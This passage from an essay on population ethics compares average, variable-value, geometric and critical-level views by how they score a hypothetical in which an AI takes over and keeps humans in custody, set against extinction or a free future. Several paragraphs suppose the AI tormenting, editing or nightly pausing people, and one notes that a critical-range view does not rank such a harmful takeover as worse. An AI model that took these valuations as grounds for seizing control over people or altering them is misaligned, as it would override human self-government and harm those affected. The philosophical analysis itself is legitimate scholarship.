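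Another reply is that rival theories have the same problem. Mogensen acknowledges that people often see dependence on distant lives as a significant drawback of the average view, but he thinks it is very hard to avoid entirely, particularly once a theory must also evaluate risks. If he is right, the objection is a weaker reason to prefer another theory, but the dependence is no more plausible, and the total view at least avoids it when comparing outcomes that are certain. Sider thinks the hermit case refutes the average view but not every view on which extra lives count for less.

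### Tarsney's argument from solipsism

Solipsism is the hypothesis that oneself is the only person who exists. Tarsney argues that even a tiny credence in solipsism should make a follower of the average view selfish, because one person can hardly affect the mean in a vast population, but one's own welfare is the mean if solipsism is true.

Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion (10^-9). She thinks that if solipsism is false, 10^18 beings with welfare exist over all time, including wild mammals. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

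| Option | Change in the mean if others exist | Change in the mean if solipsism is true | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | 10^-12 | 0 | about 10^-12 |
| Help herself | 10^-18 | 1 | about 10^-9 |

Ava is almost certain that helping others would do a million times as much good as helping herself. But helping herself has a thousand times the expected value, because in the unlikely case that she is alone, she can raise the mean by one unit. In effect, she gives her own interests a billion times as much weight as anyone else's.

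Tarsney argues that a credence much lower than hers would be overconfident, though hers may look arbitrary. He suggests that people should give at least a 10% chance to the world being fundamentally different from how it seems, and at least a tenth of that to alternatives someone has already thought of. That leaves at least 1% to divide among the known alternatives, and solipsism does not seem vastly less plausible than the rest. In an informal survey on social media, 32 people gave solipsism a median probability of 1%.

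The argument is weaker if only humans count and there are few of them. If the example's 10^11 past and present people were the only people ever to live, Ava's gift would raise the mean by 10^-5, far more than the expected 10^-9 from helping herself. With 10^17 more people in a free future, the gift would raise the mean by only 10^-11, so she should again help herself instead. The more people Ava expects there to be, the more selfish she should be.

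A choice between extinction and custody is different because it can change the mean itself. Suppose that Ava counts only humans and can give up one unit of her own welfare to make custody more likely and extinction less likely. Custody raises the mean by 0.5, so if her credence in solipsism is 10^-9, she should make the sacrifice when it shifts the probability by more than two in a billion. If her credence were 1%, the shift would have to be more than two percentage points, and few people could expect to have that much influence. Tarsney acknowledges that being able to influence future population sizes complicates this kind of reasoning.

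One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Tarsney notes that this has serious drawbacks, and it would not solve a broader problem. Even without solipsism, the average view gives much more weight to possible worlds with few people, because each unit of welfare there changes the mean more. The same improvement to one life raises the mean about 500,000 times as much in custody as in the large free future. Someone who thought custody had a 1% chance, which is too large to ignore, and the free future a 99% chance should therefore give custody about 5,000 times as much weight when deciding whether to make that improvement.

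Another response is to change how the view handles risk. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Teruji Thomas to rank gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected population size. This avoids the argument from solipsism, but it can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose there are two options, and the outcome of each depends on the same fair coin toss. The first gives one person at welfare 10 on heads and nine people at 20 on tails, while the second gives nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second has the higher mean however the coin lands, but it scores 12 under Thomas's rule and the first scores 19.

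A forum post, *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, instead challenges Ava's credence in solipsism. It appeals to the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, in proportion to their number. If 10^18 people exist unless solipsism is true, the principle would reduce a credence of 10^-9 in solipsism to about 10^-27, and Ava's own interests would count for hardly more than anyone else's. But the principle also favours hypotheses on which infinitely many people exist. If one of those is true, even a large free future would probably leave the mean unchanged, and the average view would give no reason to prefer that future to custody, or custody to extinction.

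## Variable-value views: extra lives count for less as numbers grow

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views, meant to avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the problem of Adam and Eve. Hurka (1983) was probably the first to propose one, in *Value and population size*. He thought many people believe that population growth has more value when numbers are low than when they are high, even apart from its effects on those who already exist.

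Hurka supported this with an analogy to endangered species. People make great efforts to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few, and perhaps human lives also add less value as they become more common. Hurka began from the value that Aquinas, Leibniz and Kant seem to have placed on preserving animal species, and proposed extending the idea to humanity, according to Grill's (2015) article on the badness of human extinction, *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*.

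### Hurka's two principles

Hurka's simpler principle, V1, multiplies mean welfare by a number that depends on the size of the population:

value = mean welfare × g(n)

On variable-value views, a population's value is its mean welfare multiplied by g(n), where n is the number of people. As n grows, g rises more and more slowly and never passes a fixed ceiling. When n is small, g is almost proportional to n, so twice as many equally happy people have almost twice the value. When n is very large, g is close to its ceiling, and value depends almost entirely on mean welfare. The ceiling blocks the Repugnant Conclusion because, if g cannot exceed 1, a population in which everyone has welfare 0.1 can never be worth more than 0.1, however large it is.

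The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later stated a full version of this rule, number-dampened utilitarianism, which also covers populations where some people live better than others. It becomes the total view when g is a straight line and the average view when g is constant. Grill adds that Ng allowed a figure that reflects inequality to replace the mean.

Hurka preferred a second principle, V2, on which raising the mean also matters less the higher it already is. On V1, doubling mean welfare always increases an outcome's value more than doubling the number of people does. That seems wrong when only a handful of people are left and humanity is close to dying out. If V2 uses the square root of the mean, doubling the mean multiplies value by only about 1.41, so in a small population it is better to double the number of people.

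### Custody's score on V1

A simple curve with the right shape is g(n) = n/(n + s), where s is the saturation scale. A population of size s gets half the maximum weight, and one a hundred times larger gets 99% of it. Since the mean multiplied by n is total welfare, V1 becomes:

value = total welfare / (n + s)

This is the average view's formula with s imaginary people at welfare zero added to every outcome. Adding them solves a problem the average view had when it counted only future lives. An empty future now has a value of 0 without a special stipulation, and a single survivor at welfare 2, who previously tied with the free future, now scores about 1/s as much.

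The table gives custody's relative score for several saturation scales. The last column changes the example by lowering welfare in custody to 0.8.

| Saturation scale | Later lives only | All of history | All of history, custody at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 10^11 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 10^12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

When people in custody live as well as free people, and the free future is much larger than both the past and the saturation scale, the score over all of history is roughly:

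relative score ≈ kept lives / (past lives + kept lives + s)

This formula differs from the average view's only in adding s, which lowers the score just as s more past people would. Custody scores close to the average view's 0.5 if s is far below 10^11, but only 0.01 if s is 10^13. Even 0.01 is ten thousand times custody's score on the total view.

As on the average view, the length of custody matters, but the size of the free future hardly does once it is well above s. If s is 10^11 and only later lives count, a thousand years of custody scores 0.001 and ten million years scores 0.91. Both scores would be the same if the free future held 10^32 lives instead of 10^17. The total view ranked the free future that goes badly, with 10^17 people at welfare 0.000003, above custody. V1, applied to later lives alone, ranks custody higher unless s exceeds about 2 × 10^17.

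V1 and V2 give the same scores when only later lives count and people in custody live as well as free people. When people in custody live worse, V2 scores custody higher than V1 does. For example, if their welfare is 1 instead of 2 and s is 10^11, custody scores 0.25 under V1 and 0.35 under the square-root version of V2.

In all these figures, n is the number of people who live over the whole period. According to Grill, Hurka instead evaluated the population alive at each moment and then added up the results over time. That would greatly lower custody's score. Even if ten million people at a time had as much value as ten billion, custody could score at most 0.001, because the free future would last a thousand times as long. Past people would make no difference, because they would add the same amount to every outcome.

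Most later writers evaluate whole lives instead, and Grill agrees. He doubts that a life has a definite value at each moment, or that such values would add up to the value of the whole life. Adding up moments also brings back the objection that it could be better to let unhappy people die. Grill thinks Hurka was aware of this problem but saw no way to avoid it.

### When adding good lives makes things worse

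With this curve, adding people improves an outcome only if their welfare is above total welfare divided by n + s. If 10^11 people have lived at welfare 1 before extinction, that threshold is 0.91 when s is 10^10 and 0.5 when s is 10^11. Custody at welfare 0.8 therefore ranks below extinction in the first row of the table and above it in the second. The ranking reverses at s = 2.5 × 10^10.

V1 avoids the Adam and Eve problem, because with any saturation scale above about 0.02, it is better for them to create a hundred more people at welfare 99. But the threshold still depends on how many people lived in the past and how well they lived, so the hermit argument applies to V1 as well as to the average view. Hudson concluded that Hurka's compromise faces almost all the objections that are fatal to the average view, "and more besides".

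A larger saturation scale makes this problem less serious, but it also lowers custody's score. Lowering the threshold to 0.1, so that only lives barely worth living count as losses, requires s = 9 × 10^11. Custody at welfare 2 would then score 0.09 over all of history. Custody can score a third only if adding lives at any level below 0.5 to the past makes things worse. Anyone who favours V1 because it gives custody a respectable score must therefore accept that adding many good lives would make things worse. The threshold also barely changes when an outcome adds few people compared with n + s. This helps explain why, as Tarsney and Thomas show, such views come to agree with critical-level views when the background population is large enough.

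V1 also implies what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Suppose that s is 10^10. If an AI keeps 100 billion people at welfare 0.8, V1 gives history a value of 0.857. If it instead keeps three billion people at welfare −1, the value is 0.858. V1 therefore ranks adding three billion bad lives slightly above adding 100 billion good ones, though it ranks both below extinction, which has a value of 0.909.

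Changing the curve would not help. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, study a broad class of principles that includes V1, Ng's version and critical-level views. They prove that any member of the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion if inequalities within a group eventually become negligible as the total population grows. To avoid both conclusions, a variable-value view has to let some people's welfare remain important however many others there are.

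### Geometrism

Sider described a view that does this, which he called geometrism. It ranks good lives from best to worst, counts the best one in full, and gives each further life slightly less weight:

value of good lives = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

u₁ is the welfare of the best life, u₂ that of the next best, and so on, and r is a number slightly above 1. Bad lives go into a separate sum of the same kind, starting with the worst. Adding a good life therefore always improves an outcome and adding a bad one makes it worse, so geometrism avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the weights add up to a finite number.

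If r is 1 + 10^-10, the weights add up to about 10^10, which plays a similar role to the saturation scale. After the best 10^11 lives, the next one gets only about 0.005% of full weight. If people in custody live at welfare 2, they rank ahead of everyone in the past and receive almost all the weight. Custody then scores 0.99995, and its million-fold disadvantage in numbers hardly matters. Even 100,000 years of custody would score 0.63, compared with 0.09 on the average view.

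If people in custody live at welfare 0.5, past people come before them, and custody scores 0.00002. The score is still positive, as it would be at any welfare level above zero, but it has fallen by a factor of more than 40,000 while welfare has fallen by a factor of four. At welfare 1.5, the score would be about 0.5. The size of the score depends almost entirely on whether the AI produces some of the best lives in history.

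How the rest live therefore matters little. Suppose the AI keeps a tenth of the population at a welfare level of 3 and everyone else at 0.1. Mean welfare in custody drops from 2 to 0.39, but custody's score rises to 1.26, higher than the score of a free future in which everyone lives at 2. Greaves makes the same objection with two people, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. If Jim gives Bob 40 units, they both end up at 60, and geometrism counts this as worse. Some philosophers think equality has no value in itself, but hardly anyone thinks it is an improvement to take from the worse off and give the same amount to the better off.

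Sider invented geometrism to refute Hudson's claim that the hermit argument defeats every compromise between the total and average views. He did not endorse it, and he acknowledged its extreme implications for distribution. He also found another version of the hermit argument that applies to it. If someone creates two hermits at different welfare levels, the number of ancient Egyptians who lived at levels between them affects how much the less happy hermit counts compared with the happier one. Under geometrism, the Egyptians cannot make it worse to add a good life, but they can change which hermit it is better to help.

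### What could justify a saturation scale

V1 is still the more plausible of the two, despite its problems with good lives, but it needs a value for s. Custody's score over all of history is 0.48 at one scale in the table and 0.01 at another, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either scale.

The analogy with endangered species concerns how many animals are alive at one time, so it fits Hurka's own moment-by-moment calculation better than a calculation over all of history. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions, but their former abundance did not make the last flock less worth saving. If humans are similar, the 10^11 people of the past should not reduce the value of the people an AI keeps.

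*Rarity and endangerment* explains the value of rare animals differently. It argues that individual members of a valuable species typically have value as means to preserving it, and that this value tends to grow exponentially as they become rarer. On this view, a new person would have extra value only while humanity needed more people to survive. Ten million people in secure custody might already be enough, in which case the explanation would support valuing humanity's survival but not any particular discount on extra lives as the population grows.

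John Broome comes closer to suggesting a figure. Grill reports that Broome, in *Weighing Lives*, accepts a view on which the earliest human lives have more value than later ones, and thinks this extra value has already been fully realised because there are so many people. Building that into V1 would mean choosing a saturation scale well below 10^11. Custody would then score close to 0.5 over all of history, but V1 would also rate lives at 0.8 low, as the average view does.

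*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on how much numbers matter to people. Participants favoured populations with more total welfare and populations with higher average welfare, and their preference for the larger total grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect. They also considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This pattern fits a compromise between the total and average views better than either view alone, but it does not show where extra lives should start to count for less. The effect of reflection suggests that a considered answer might be closer to the total view.

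An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, asked participants to rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people. When everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better, compared with 35% when lives were merely good. Only 12% were indifferent between smaller and larger populations with the same level of welfare, which means that many participants must have preferred fewer happy people to more. The total view, the average view and V1 do not support that preference. Some participants' comments suggest they were worried about overpopulation, although the question was meant to be about the value of the lives themselves.

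When everyone had a bad life, 69% thought the smaller population was better. Numbers seem to matter more to people when lives are bad, and V1 fits this poorly because it discounts additional bad lives too. With s at 10^10 and only later lives counted, the outcome is worth −1.82 if an AI keeps 10^11 people at welfare −2. If it kept a million times as many people at that level, the value would fall only to −2.

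People may also weigh suffering more heavily than V1 does within a population of fixed size. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, one group of participants considered a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy. On average, they said about 76% would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. A custody population with 70% of people at welfare 2 and 30% at −2 has a mean of 0.8, so V1 ranks it above an empty future, but it would fall short of the 76% threshold. The researchers compared the happiness to falling in love and the unhappiness to torture, so participants may simply have thought the suffering was more intense than the happiness.

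In another experiment, 356 participants saw a scale from −100 to +100, intended to make the two comparable. They still required about 72% of people to be happy when happiness and suffering were both extreme, and about 65% when both were mild. Mean welfare might therefore not be the right quantity for V1 to multiply.

Intuitions about large numbers are also suspect. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, though few would say on reflection that the extra 198,000 birds have no value. The feeling that numbers stop mattering after a few billion people could come from the same insensitivity, which would make it weak evidence for any saturation scale. David Reinstein, summarizing two outside evaluations of the nine experiments, called them a strong start but wanted more research before drawing confident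 conclusions about what people think.

### The calibration argument

A more demanding test of s begins with a judgement about one good life. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, adapt an argument that the economist Matthew Rabin made about risk. Rabin showed that a person whose choices follow expected utility theory, and who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount at all. A mild-looking attitude to small gambles forces an extreme attitude to large ones. Spears and Stefánsson find a similar connection between adding one person and comparing whole populations:

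1. Suppose that humanity's future is vast and splendid, so that the average life over all of history is much better than that of a happy professor in a rich country today.
2. The professor's life is very good by present standards, and nobody else is worse off because of it. So its addition does not make history worse.
3. But the professor lowers the average. For the addition not to be a loss, the value of having one more person must make up for that, so g must still be rising noticeably even at this enormous population size.
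4. A curve of the usual shape that is still rising there is almost straight at smaller sizes, where the view will therefore agree closely with the total view.

The argument requires only that someone would accept the judgement about the professor if the future were splendid, not that the future will be splendid.

Spears and Stefánsson quantify this by combining 120 billion past people with a large hypothetical future, chosen to reflect optimistic hopes for humanity. They compare ten billion very well-off people with a larger population whose welfare is only 1% as high. On the total view, the larger population is better once it exceeds a trillion people. On number-dampened utilitarianism, adjusted so that the professor is not a loss, the threshold is 1.30 trillion. On rank-discounted utilitarianism, which resembles geometrism but gives the most weight to the worst off, it is 1.13 trillion.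 The latter two views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form, since some populations are too good for any number of poor lives to outweigh. But anyone who finds the total view's verdict repugnant in this case should find a threshold of 1.30 trillion almost as repugnant. Spears and Stefánsson do not think that a theory has to avoid such verdicts.

Custody does badly on both adjusted views. The curve g(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α), where α acts as the saturation scale, reproduces the figure of 1.30 trillion when α is about 2.35 × 10^12, the lowest value allowed. Custody scores about 0.04 on that curve and about 0.02 on the rank-discounted view.

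The free future in the main example is far larger, and it puts more pressure on s. With the curve n/(n + s), adding a life is not a loss only if:

s ≥ population × (mean welfare / welfare of the added life − 1)

Suppose the professor lives at welfare 1 and 10^17 people live at welfare 2. Then s must be at least 10^17. At that scale, even the free future gets only half the maximum weight, and custody scores two in a million, just twice its score on the total view.

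The saturation scale s is part of the theory, so it must have the same value when evaluating custody and the free future. Setting s at 10^11 would keep custody's score at a third or a half, but any life below 1.999998 would then make the free future worse. In the example, that includes the life of everyone who has lived so far.

A defender of V1 might accept this. The professor lowers the value of the free future by only about 10^-17, on a scale where that future is worth 2, and perhaps nobody has reliable intuitions about such small differences. But the argument depends only on whether the change is for the worse. Anyone who accepts that a very good life can make history worse has lost one of the main reasons for preferring V1 to the average view.

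Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge another reply, which is to limit how much one person's welfare can contribute to an outcome. If the professor's life is already close to the limit, the excellent lives of the future count for hardly more, so the professor hardly lowers the average. But the limit would have to be very tight. To keep s at 10^11, the average life in the free future could count for at most a millionth more than the professor's. Beyond some point, even enormous improvements to the lives of well-off people would then have almost no value. The milder adjustment in V2, which uses the square root of the mean, is not enough, because s must still be at least a third of 10^17 and custody scores four in a million.

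A defender could also choose an unusual curve. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, an earlier working paper by Spears and Stefánsson (2021), gives a version of the argument for every rule that multiplies average welfare by a steadily flattening curve. If there will be ten trillion people, and their average welfare is ten times that of the added life, then ten trillion lives at any positive level are better than ten billion lives about ten times as good. The total view would still prefer the ten trillion if the ten billion lives were almost a thousand times as good, so this general result leaves variable-value views much more room to disagree with the total view.

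Such a curve could reach half its height within the first few billion lives and then rise in a straight line until 10^17 lives. It would just pass the professor test in the example's free future and, with only later lives counted, still give custody a score of about 0.5. But it would fail the test in an equally splendid future of 10^15 people, and it is hard to see why the professor should be a loss there but not in a future a hundred times larger. If the professor must not be a loss in a splendid future of any size from 10^11 to 10^17, the curve has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the population. Custody, with a millionth as many lives as the free future, can then score at most about 0.001.

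Hurka's original method, which adds up value moment by moment, avoids the argument because it compares the professor only with people alive at the same time, most of whom are worse off. The saturation scale can then be as small as one likes. But because the free future lasts a thousand times as long as custody, this method also gives custody at most 0.001.

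## Critical-level and critical-range views: lives must pass a threshold

Variable-value views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by making what a life adds depend on who else exists. Critical-level views use a simpler method. They subtract a fixed amount c, the critical level, from every life's welfare and add up what is left:

value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If c is zero, this is the total view. If c is positive, a life with welfare between zero and c is good for the person who lives it, but adding it makes the outcome worse. So no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a population of happy people.

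### The case for a positive critical level

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the view in 1984 and later defended it with Walter Bossert. Much of their argument concerns people whom a choice does not affect. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) describes a parent deciding how to use some resources. If the resources go to the parent's disabled child, the parent has a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6.

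Because outcomes are whole histories, the average includes Euclid's welfare too. If his welfare was 4, the mean is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so the average view favours helping the disabled child. If it was −10, the mean is 1/3 with one child and 1/2 with two, so the average view favours having the second child. Blackorby and colleagues think Euclid should be irrelevant. They propose existence independence, a condition under which a ranking does not depend on the welfare or existence of anyone whose life is the same in the outcomes compared. The condition is also practical, since nobody knows how well the long dead lived. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) had already used a related condition about the welfare of the dead to characterise critical-level views.

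Euclid makes no difference under the total view either, but that view favours having the second child, because 12 units of welfare are more than 11. Many people think this is wrong. With a critical level of c, the family contributes 11 − 2c with one child and 12 − 3c with two, so any c above 1 favours helping the child who already exists.

Defenders of the total view can reply that adding someone with a life worth living is an improvement if it affects nobody else. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, reject this principle, partly because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. They prove this with a general version of the mere addition paradox, and a positive critical level blocks the proof's first step. They also argue that nobody gains by coming into existence, because people who do not exist have no interests. This explains why adding a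 good life might not be an improvement, but not why it could make things worse, since nobody loses by coming into existence with a good life either.

Another motive, Mogensen reports, is to give weight to long, unfragmented lives. One long life at welfare 10 counts for more than two lives half as long at welfare 5 each, because the view subtracts the critical level c once instead of twice.

### Custody above and below the threshold

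Suppose c is 1.5. Each life at welfare 2 counts for 0.5, so custody adds 5 × 10^10 units of value and is better than extinction. If the welfare of people in custody is 1.4 instead, each life counts for −0.1, so custody is worse than extinction by 10^10 units. Keeping ten times as many people at that level would make the loss ten times as large.

The people of the past, at welfare 1, count for −0.5 each. But they do so in every outcome, so they cancel out of the comparison, however many of them there were:

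relative score = 10^-6 × (welfare in custody − c) / (welfare in the free future − c)

The table gives scores in millionths, against a free future at welfare 2.

| Critical level | Custody at 2 | Custody at 1.6 | Custody at 1.4 | Custody at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 1.9 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −9 |

If people in custody live as well as free people, custody scores one in a million at any critical level below 2. If they live worse, a positive critical level lowers the score. For instance, if their welfare is 1.6 and the critical level c is 1.5, custody scores 2 × 10^-7, a quarter of its score on the total view. So avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself make custody a better substitute for freedom. The average view and V1 gave custody higher scores because they discount population size, whereas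 a critical-level view counts the last of 10^17 lives as much as the first.

A critical level favors custody if the free future goes badly. If the free future's 10^17 people have welfare of 0.000003, each of them counts for almost −1.5, and the free future is far worse than extinction. Custody at welfare 2 is then the best of the three outcomes. But a critical level can also rank a free future below extinction when its people live quite well. At 1.4, they would be better off than the average person so far, yet their future would be a million times as far below extinction as custody at 1.4.

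These results change if extinction deprives each of the eight billion people alive of half a lifetime's welfare and custody does not. Custody then starts with a gain of 4 × 10^9 units, which the critical level does not reduce because these people exist either way. Custody at 1.4 would be better than extinction if it lasted less than 400,000 years, the time it would take to add 4 × 10^10 lives, and worse if it lasted longer. If later people could live no better than 1.4, it would be best for the AI to look after the people already alive and let humanity die out after them.

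The length of each life matters too. If people in custody lived for two centuries at welfare 4, instead of one century at welfare 2, half as many would ever live and total welfare would be the same, but with c at 1.5, custody's score would rise to 2.5 in a million. Even if the same ten million people lived for the whole million years, the score would approach 4 in a million. If everyone lived for fifty years at welfare 1, custody would be worse than extinction, although people would be just as happy at any given time.

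Critical levels also make quality of life more important relative to survival. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a 10% risk of extinction this century, with 10^16 future people at an average welfare of 10 if humanity survives. One donation would reduce the risk to 9.99%, and another would raise average welfare to 10.01. On the total view, reducing the risk is better. With a critical level of 4, raising welfare is slightly better, because each future life counts for only 6 but an improvement to it still counts in full. The effect can be much larger in custody. With a critical level of 1.5, raising welfare from 1.6 to 1.7 doubles the value that custody adds, compared with an increase of about 6% on the total view.

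### Good lives that are worse than torment

Suppose an AI torments 10^11 people at welfare −10. If the critical level c is 1.5, each life contributes −11.5, and the outcome is worse than extinction by 1.15 × 10^12 units. Now suppose instead that humanity governs itself for a billion years, and 10^17 people have lives worth living at welfare 1.4. Each life contributes −0.1, and the outcome is worse than extinction by 10^16 units. The critical-level view therefore ranks the torment above the free future.

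This is an instance of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that any population of awful lives, however large, is better than some population of good lives. V1 can also rank adding bad lives above adding good ones, but it limits how much value extra lives can add or take away. On a critical-level view, adding more lives slightly below c makes the outcome worse without limit.

Blackorby and colleagues defend positive critical levels despite this drawback. They prove that a view implies either the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion if it meets their basic conditions, ignores the welfare of unaffected people and always counts adding a bad life as a loss. This result does not apply to the average view or V1, because their rankings can depend on the welfare of unaffected people.

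In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley objects that a single threshold also gives tiny differences too much weight. A long life full of triumphs and disasters might be just above a threshold of 1.5, and the pain of a hangnail might bring it just below. One life without the hangnail would then be better than any number of lives with it. For an AI keeping a human population, the same small change to everyone's life would determine whether it should keep as many people as possible or none.

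Moving the threshold does not remove the problem. Enough lives just above c can outweigh any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives just below c are worse than any population of awful ones. A higher c makes the first result easier to accept, because lives just above it are quite good, but it makes the second harder to accept, because lives just below it are almost as good.

### A range of thresholds

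Many people doubt that there is only one welfare level at which adding a life is neutral. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, quote Broome's remark that "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral". Critical-range views are meant to capture this by using every critical level c in an interval. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for every c in the interval. If different values of c give opposite rankings, the outcomes are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

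If the critical range runs from 0 to 1.5, custody at welfare 1 is incomparable with extinction, because it adds 10^11 units of value when the critical level c is 0 and subtracts 5 × 10^10 when c is 1.5. Keeping a thousand times as many people at that level would still be neither better nor worse than extinction. A free future at welfare 2 is better than both custody and extinction.

If people in custody also live at 2, custody is better than extinction and scores one in a million for every c in the range. If they live at 1.6, custody is still better than extinction for every c, but its score falls from 8 × 10^-7 to 2 × 10^-7 as c rises. Custody at 1.6 would be incomparable with a gamble that offers a chance of the free future between those two figures, and extinction otherwise.

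Critical-range views have a milder version of the problem with torment. With this range, a free future at 1.4 is neither better nor worse than one in which the AI torments 10^11 people.

### Neutral lives that cancel gains and losses

Broome pointed out that even if adding people at welfare 1 is neutral, it changes how other gains and losses count. This problem is known as greedy neutrality.

Suppose again that extinction would deprive eight billion people of half a lifetime's welfare each. If an AI spares them this loss and nobody else is ever born, the outcome is better than extinction by 4 × 10^9 units for every c. If the AI also keeps 10^11 later people at welfare 1, the outcome is better than extinction by 1.04 × 10^11 units when c is 0, but worse by 4.6 × 10^10 units when c is 1.5. Custody and extinction are then incomparable, despite the benefit to the eight billion. Just over 8 ×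 10^9 later lives, or about 80,000 years of custody, would be enough to make them so.

Losses can disappear in the same way. Suppose humanity could end peacefully, with everyone alive today living out their life. Instead, an AI takes over, lowers the welfare of each of the eight billion people alive by five units, and then keeps 10^11 later people at welfare 1. The takeover is better than the peaceful end by 6 × 10^10 if c is 0, and worse by 9 × 10^10 if c is 1.5. On a critical-range view, the takeover does not count as worse, even though it harms everyone alive and adds only lives that are supposed to be neutral.

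Some philosophers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson, accept greedy neutrality. Thornley makes it harder to accept by considering lives with nothing bad in them, such as a life of dreamless sleep with a little happiness. If such a life has welfare 0.1, adding 3.6 × 10^16 of them to the large free future makes that future no longer better than extinction. Adding enough of them makes it no better than a future of torment.

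Thornley also argues that a range only partly solves the problem of tiny differences. A life of only sleep and happiness might be just above the range, and one with a second less happiness just inside it. No number of the shorter lives would then be better than a single longer one, even though together they could contain far more happiness and no suffering.

### Bands, ranges and sets

Bossert and colleagues show that critical-range and critical-band utilitarianism, which writers often treat as the same theory, are different. When two populations differ in size, critical-range utilitarianism requires the better outcome to be better for every critical level c in the interval, while critical-band utilitarianism requires it only to be at least as good for every c.

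The rules can disagree when the interval includes its endpoints. If it runs from 0 to 1.5 inclusive, custody at exactly 1.5 is as good as extinction when c is 1.5 and better for every lower c. The band rule therefore ranks custody above extinction, while the range rule leaves them incomparable. If the interval excludes its endpoints, the rules always agree.

The critical set contains the welfare levels at which adding a life gives an outcome incomparable with the original. It equals the interval used in the calculation under the range rule, but under the band rule it excludes the endpoints even if the interval includes them.

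Bossert and colleagues also show why a critical set should have no gaps. Suppose that adding a life at 0.5 or 1.2 leaves outcomes incomparable, but adding one at 0.8 is an improvement. A life at 1.2 is at least as good as one at 0.8, so adding it should also be an improvement, which contradicts the assumption that the outcomes are incomparable. Similarly, if adding a life at 0.8 made things worse, adding one at 0.5 would also have to make things worse.

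They favour sets without endpoints, because if adding a life at some level has no value in itself, adding a very slightly better or worse life should plausibly have none either. This choice affects how custody ranks only if people's welfare falls exactly on an endpoint, so the location of the endpoints matters much more than whether the set includes them.

### When one life becomes two

Subtracting c from every life requires a way to count lives. Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a different person, Leah. Emile comes out unchanged at the lowest setting, and the person who comes out at the highest setting is exactly like Leah.

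Suppose the years before the machine have a total welfare of 5 and the years after it have 4. With a critical level of 4, the two periods together are worth 5 if they belong to one life (9 − 4), which is more than an ordinary life at welfare 8, worth 4. If they belong to two lives, they are worth only 1 (1 + 0), which is less than an ordinary life at welfare 6, worth 2. If there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, a few cells and faint memories could determine whether the same years are worth 5 or 1.

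Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that kept humans would probably want to edit them, so such cases could arise in custody. Suppose the AI edits everyone halfway through a century, and each half has welfare 1. If the critical level c is 1.5, each person's century is worth 0.5 if the editing preserves their life and −1 if it starts a new one. Custody is better than extinction in the first case and worse in the second, although everyone has the same experiences in both.

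A defender could subtract more of c as the edited person becomes less like the original. Thornley replies with a case in which a scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun at welfare 9 or a new person at welfare 10. With a critical level of 4, the duplicate is better if the view subtracts less than 3 from his welfare. The amount subtracted might depend on how closely he resembles the pharaoh, perhaps even on whether the pharaoh liked honey. This is awkward for people who adopted critical levels so that they could ignore long-dead people such as Euclid.

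They could avoid it by holding that a life cannot resume once it has stopped. The duplicate would then have a new life, however similar he was to the original. But a wonderful life with frequent, momentary gaps would become a series of short lives, and c would be subtracted for each. If pausing an upload counts as such a gap, an AI that paused each person every night, perhaps without their noticing, would turn a century at welfare 2 into more than 36,000 lives, worth about −55,000 in total with c at 1.5.

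Critical-level views also have trouble with copying. If c applies to each copy, a population whose members keep splitting and living happily could be worse than any population of awful lives. If c does not apply to copies, enough copies with experiences barely worth having would be better than any population of wonderful lives, which is the kind of result critical levels were meant to avoid. Thornley concludes that these cases favour the total view. They are less of a problem if people in custody remain biological and unedited, but they make critical-level views very hard to apply to digital humans.

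### Imprecise exchange rates

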